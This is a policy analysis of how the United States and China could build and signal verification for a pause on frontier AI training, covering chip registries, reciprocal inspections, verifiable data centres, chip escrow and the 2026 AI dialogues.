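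This argument is largely right about ability. Officials who enforce export controls learn to trace serial numbers, question distributors and recognise false paperwork. Smugglers also test the tools in ways that no laboratory can. If they find a way to fake a chip's location in 2028, engineers can fix the flaw before a treaty depends on the tools.

The inherited tracking system would have large gaps, however. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in its survey of leading AI supercomputers. The Chip Security Act would cover none of those machines. It also wouldn't cover chips that China makes for itself, and there will be more of these if tracking drives Chinese buyers to Huawei.

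China would also have to trust tools that the United States had spent years using against it. American officials would hold the records and run or supervise the landmark servers, and Chinese companies would have had strong reason to learn how to deceive those servers. A treaty could put the system under joint control, but the two sides would first have to replace or re-examine much of it.

Congress could fill the largest gap by extending the registry to chips inside the United States. This should be cheaper than starting over, because the systems and staff would already exist. It would also be a slightly stronger signal to Beijing than the Chip Security Act, since preventing smuggling to China is a weaker reason to register chips in Texas than chips in Malaysia. But Beijing could still see other reasons for the extension, because smugglers sometimes buy their chips in the United States, and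 a government planning a takeover would want the same list.

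## Designs that would cost a racing state more than a pausing one

A government that wanted its halt infrastructure to reassure a rival would have to design it with that in mind. Four tests help to show whether a given piece of it would:

- Can the rival see it?
- Does it hurt a racing state more than a pausing one?
- Is it hard to repurpose?
- Does it make a halt cheaper?

A rival can learn only from what it can observe, preferably with its own staff and instruments. Unequal harm matters because an extra loss for the racing state separated the two types in the earlier game. If a tool has other uses, the rival has another explanation for the spending. A tool that makes a halt easier mainly improves a state's ability to halt, so it may be worth building even if the rival learns nothing from it.

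### Counting one's own chips first

A registry meant to reassure a rival would, unlike the Chip Security Act, start with domestic chips, because a government would most easily break a halt at home. Patell and Guest note that other countries could rule out secret American AI projects only if someone tracked large amounts of compute inside the United States.

A domestic registry of computing clusters does not reassure a rival that can't read it, but sharing the full list would help the rival choose targets. A cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes a set of data without revealing it, could ease this problem. The government would publish a new commitment every three months and keep the list secret. If the two countries later agreed on a halt, the government would hand over the list, and the rival could confirm that nobody had rewritten it. A state that planned to hide a cluster would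 have to leave it off the list years in advance, and could not correct the record if satellites later found the building. A state that intended to pause would lose almost nothing. Until the government handed over the list, however, the rival would know only that some list existed.

### Letting the rival inspect

Under reciprocal inspection, each country would pick sites from the other's list and send its own staff at short notice. If the host picked the sites, a racing state would show the visitors only those with no sign of racing.

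Suppose a racing state hides work at 5 of its 100 declared sites. Inspectors who visit 10 sites at random have a 42 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the five, and those who visit 20 have a 68 per cent chance. In the earlier game, the racing state spent 8 on building to gain 15, so it stayed out if it expected to lose more than another 7. With 10 visits, it would stay out if exposure meant losing more than about 17. With 20 visits, a loss of a little over 10 would be enough. Both thresholds assume that inspectors recognise what they find.

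The signal is weaker before a halt than these figures suggest. Until a halt is agreed, training a huge model breaks no rule, so a racing state can do it openly. Early inspections would catch only a state that was already hiding something, such as a reserve of undeclared chips. A racing state might also admit inspectors now and expel them later, as Soviet officials made American seismologists switch off their instruments once nuclear testing resumed. A ten-year inspection agreement would make this harder, because expelling the inspectors early would warn the rival.

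### Developing the checks in the open

A state that intends to cheat would like verification tools to have flaws that only it knows about. It loses that advantage if engineers publish the designs and let the other side attack them.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two projects that have begun some of this work. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, with devices that tap the network cables and a system that repeats computations to check them. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo has a commercial interest in the field, so the published failures will be better evidence than its own optimistic claims.

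IFP proposes a larger contest. Each team would run a small cluster of less than one megawatt and join mock agreements about what its chips may do. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement unnoticed or for proving that another team had broken one. National AI institutes could enter, and if a Chinese team took part, both governments could learn from the same results.

IFP also wants American intelligence agencies to look for ways around the checks. This would help engineers fix flaws, but a government that kept the flaws secret could use them to cheat. A rival would therefore learn more from a rule that the agencies must share what they find than from the size of the research budget. IFP's historical model is Project Vela, in which the United States developed ways to monitor Soviet compliance with the 1963 partial test ban, but which gave Soviet officials no better view of American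 testing.

### A fully verifiable data centre

IFP's pilot data centre would combine the separate devices in one working building. Operators would declare each job, and power meters and network recorders would log it. Checkers would repeat a small random sample of the work on trusted machines and compare the results. If forbidden work made up 1 per cent of the recorded segments, repeating 300 segments chosen at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one forbidden segment.

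Amodo lists claims that an operator might prove this way, for instance that the chips are running models but not training them, or that the model in use has passed particular safety tests.

One such building proves little about a whole country. A racing state with a million chips could put 10,000 in it, run it honestly and still have 99 per cent of its chips for other work. If the state put 800,000 chips in such buildings, a secret training run could use only the other 200,000 and would take about five times as long as one using all million. A pausing state would have less reason to object to moving that many, because permitted work could continue in those buildings during a halt. The pilot would therefore mainly test whether the technology works. The number of chips a government later moved into verifiable buildings would be better evidence of its intentions.

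### Legal limits on registry data

Legislators could allow data from the chip registry to be used only to enforce a halt. They could forbid officials to share it with the armed forces or intelligence agencies, and put it in the hands of an office with no other job. The registry would then be less useful to a government that wanted it in order to seize chips for a national project.

These limits would also rule out catching smugglers, which is the main reason Congress is willing to pay for tracking. IFP's own plan, by contrast, includes a chip registry that would support intelligence collection as well as verification. One compromise would be two registries, one for chips abroad that export officials could use and one for chips at home that a separate office would guard.

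American census law shows the strength and weakness of such limits. Officials may use census answers only for statistics, and anyone who wrongfully discloses them can go to prison for up to five years. But in March 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality rules for the war, and the Census Bureau supplied data that helped the army round up Japanese Americans. A rival would have to expect something similar in a crisis over AI. The rival also could not easily tell whether officials were obeying the law, because they could copy a database without anyone abroad noticing.

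### Chips held abroad as a stake

In an escrow arrangement, a neutral third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a jurisdiction it has little control over. American companies would keep using the chips remotely. If the United States broke its promise not to threaten other countries' survival, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

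For a halt, the owner would promise to stop forbidden training. The chips could still do permitted work, such as running existing models, while the host and the rival monitored them. If inspectors proved that the owner was cheating anywhere, the host would cut the connection and disable the chips. Destroying them would be better than giving them to the rival, because a rival that stood to receive the chips would profit from a false accusation.

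Moving chips abroad also makes cheating harder, which putting money in escrow does not. A state that moved 300,000 of its one million chips out of the country would need about 43 per cent longer for a secret training run at home.

Escrow requires a promise that the owner could break, and there may be no such promise before a pause is agreed. A state could make one by promising to join a halt within 30 days if its rival accepted specified inspections. It could test the arrangement by first placing a few thousand chips in escrow, though losing so few would not deter anyone from breaking the promise.

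#### Setting the amount

The stake has to be large enough to deter a racing state but small enough for a pausing state to accept. Suppose a racing state would gain G by deceiving its rival, the chance of catching it in time is q, and setting up the escrow costs either type s. If caught, it gains nothing and loses a stake worth E. It stays out if

E > ((1 − q) × G − s) / q

The table uses a set-up cost of 2. It compares the gain of 15 from the earlier game with a gain of 100, which might apply if success brought lasting dominance.

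| Chance of catching a cheat | Stake needed if cheating gains 15 | Stake needed if cheating gains 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 390 |
| 40% | 17.5 | 145 |
| 60% | 6.7 | 63 |
| 80% | 1.3 | 22.5 |

An honest state also risks losing its chips to a false alarm. If that chance is 5 per cent and the state gains 10 from being believed, it will not stake more than 160. If cheating gains 100 and inspectors catch only one cheat in five, no stake that it would accept is large enough to deter cheating. With better monitoring, a much smaller stake is enough, so escrow cannot replace inspections.

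The stake would also lose value over time. If a country's stock of chips grew tenfold in two years, a stake of 20 per cent of the stock would shrink to 2 per cent. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the stake as the economy grows, or staking things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. A cap on each country's chips during a halt would slow the decline.

#### Fixing the release date

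If the owner knows when it will get its chips back, it can behave well until then and break its promise afterward. Patell and Guest's main answer is to hold the chips indefinitely, which remote access makes easier to accept. They also consider returning them some years after AI reaches a particular level, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

A halt is meant to keep anyone from reaching that level, so the date for returning the chips would have to depend on how the halt ended. If both countries ended it together, the host could return the chips in stages. If one country withdrew, the host would have to keep that country's chips until its rivals had had time to restart. Otherwise a country could give notice, collect its chips and start racing before its rivals were ready.

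#### Preventing recovery by force

Patell and Guest warn that a state with very powerful AI might take its chips back from the host. They partly answer this by suggesting that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw an attack on the rival, so the aggressor would have to attack the host and the rival at once. This danger should be smaller in a halt, because a cheating state would have to go undetected for some time before it had such AI. A large country could still threaten the host with sanctions. Dividing the chips among several hosts and agreeing in advance on who decides that a violation has occurred would both help.

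The politics may be harder than the engineering. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such a loss of sovereignty today. American export policy also discourages sending advanced chips to several countries that might otherwise be hosts, including Singapore and Brazil.

### How the tools and designs score

The scores below are the author's judgement. "Inspection" in the fourth row means inspection by a country's own officials.

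| Tool or design | Can the rival see it? | Does it hurt a racing state more? | Is it hard to repurpose? | Does it make a halt cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute registry | No: the owner can keep it secret | No: both types want to know where chips are | No: it helps with export controls and takeovers | Yes: officials know whom to contact |
| Location verification | Partly: the rival would need its own landmark servers | No: it mainly burdens smugglers | No: export enforcement is its main use | Partly: it finds chips but not forbidden work |
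| Hardware locks | Partly: nobody can fully examine a finished chip | Partly: only if the rival shares control | No: they can coerce foreign buyers | Yes: chips stop without a visit |
| Inspection | No: inspectors report to their own government | No: a racing state controls them | Partly: skills in checking idle sites have few other uses | Yes: trained staff are ready |
| Own chips first | Partly: the law is public but the list may not be | Partly: hiding a site becomes riskier | Partly: it does less against smuggling but helps a takeover | Yes: a halt must cover these chips |
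| Reciprocal inspection | Yes: the rival's own staff visit | Yes: a racing state has more to hide | Partly: visitors can spy | Yes: unseen cheating becomes less likely |
| Open or joint development | Yes: both sides can test the designs | Partly: secret flaws disappear, but taking part is cheap | Partly: the tools have commercial uses | Yes: better checks arrive sooner |
| Verifiable data centre | Yes: outsiders can check the work | Partly: it depends on the share of chips inside | Partly: customers may pay for the same proof | Yes: permitted work can continue |
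| Legal limits on data | Partly: the rival can read the law but not check obedience | Partly: they hinder a takeover | Partly: legislators can repeal them | No: they add procedures |
| Escrow | Yes: the host and rival can count the chips | Yes: a cheat is likelier to lose them | Partly: the host could hold them hostage | Partly: the host can stop only the chips it holds |

The basic tools do the most to make a halt easier and the least to reveal intent. Only reciprocal inspection and escrow are both visible and clearly harder on a racing state, but they are also the hardest to get a government to accept. Some designs would work better together. For example, a domestic registry would give foreign inspectors a list to choose from, and their visits would let the rival test whether the list was honest.

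### Honest states have secrets too

The main objection is that any design that exposes a racing state also exposes a pausing one to espionage and attack. In the earlier game, a pausing state would not build if exposure lowered its payoff by 3 on top of the 8 it loses by building, no matter how much more a racing state had to hide.

Checks that reveal little could help because they reduce the harm to an honest state without making it easier for a dishonest one to pass. Suppose they cut that harm from 3 to 1. The pausing state, which gains 10 from being believed, would then accept the checks, and the racing state would refuse them if it expected to lose more than another 6 from being caught.

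According to Harack, software may be better at this than people because a human inspector notices and remembers things unrelated to the agreement, and nobody can prove that the inspector has forgotten them. But both governments can read a program in full before it runs and confirm that it keeps only the answer. IFP describes a related idea in which an AI system that both sides trust examines the sensitive records, reports only whether anyone broke the agreement, and then has its memory wiped.

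The inspecting country also needs to keep its tests secret. A test of whether a model knows how to make biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that saw the questions in advance could train its model to pass. Harack's neutral data centre would protect both sides' secrets, but it would need much stronger security than today's commercial hardware offers.

These methods offer more convincing protection against espionage than against attack. Software can hide what a data centre is computing, but it cannot hide the building's location once inspectors have visited. Checks on declared sites cannot show that there are no undeclared ones. IFP proposes looking for those with satellites, infrared sensors, intercepted communications and human sources, which would mean more spying. Governments could reduce the risk by keeping AI computing away from their most sensitive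 sites, which Harack and colleagues list as good practice.

China has reason to worry that verification would double as intelligence gathering. Former American officials have defended even the talks on AI partly because they offer insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). This worry is therefore a strong objection to early inspections of military sites, but a weaker one to checks on commercial data centres, where a leak would do less damage and existing hardware may already protect secrets well enough for checks to begin.

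### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments are talking about AI but have announced nothing on verification. They agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Their negotiators discussed AI again during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

Later that month, when Xi Jinping visited Washington, the U.S. and Chinese governments set up what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. It was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments describing its purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. They also agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

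On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

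Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead over China. He described no way to check the military promise, which either a pausing or a racing state could easily make. The incident channel has a similar limit, because it depends on the caller's honesty.

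The talks could still become useful. Patell and Guest think regular diplomacy gives governments a place to negotiate costlier signals and provides fresh evidence about each other as leaders change. IFP recommends using the dialogue to discuss which verification technologies each country would accept, and whether they would check each other directly or rely on a third party. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could add a small joint test of verification equipment to the dialogue's work on model testing without slowing down either country.
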